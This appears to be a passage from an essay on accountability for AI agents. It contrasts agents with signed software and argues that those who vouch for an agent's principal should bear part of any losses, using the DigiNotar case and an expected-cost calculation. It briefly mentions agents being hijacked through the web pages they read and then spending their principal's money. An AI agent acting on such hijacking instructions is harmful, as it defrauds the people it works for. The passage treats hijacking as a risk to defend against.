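In another respect, AI agents are harder to check than signed programs. Every copy of a signed program is the same, so once one researcher has found malicious code in it, security software everywhere can block its fingerprint. Two instances of an agent with the same fingerprint may have read different web pages, so finding that one has been hijacked reveals little about the other. A hijacked instance can also spend its principal's money directly, whereas a fraudulent email or call works only if it persuades someone.

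The telephone figures suggest that whoever vouches for a principal should face a penalty for vouching for the wrong one. The evidence for this is less direct than the evidence for refusing unsigned traffic, since no country has run the same telephone system with and without such penalties, but website certificates give some support for it. In 2011 an intruder used the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar to issue false certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar and it was bankrupt within weeks, which let other authorities see the consequences of a serious failure.

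For agents, a contract could make the verifier pay part of the loss. Suppose one applicant in 200 is a straw, each straw causes losses of 20,000 dollars, and the verifier has to pay half:

expected cost to the verifier = 1/200 × 20,000 × 1/2 = 50 dollars per applicant

The verifier would then have reason to spend up to 50 dollars more per applicant on a check that caught every straw. If it bore none of the loss, the same check would only add to its costs and drive away customers. The share can also be too high. A verifier that bore the whole loss might turn away new firms, foreign firms and others whose records are hard to check, and those applicants would be more tempted to rent an account from someone who had already passed.
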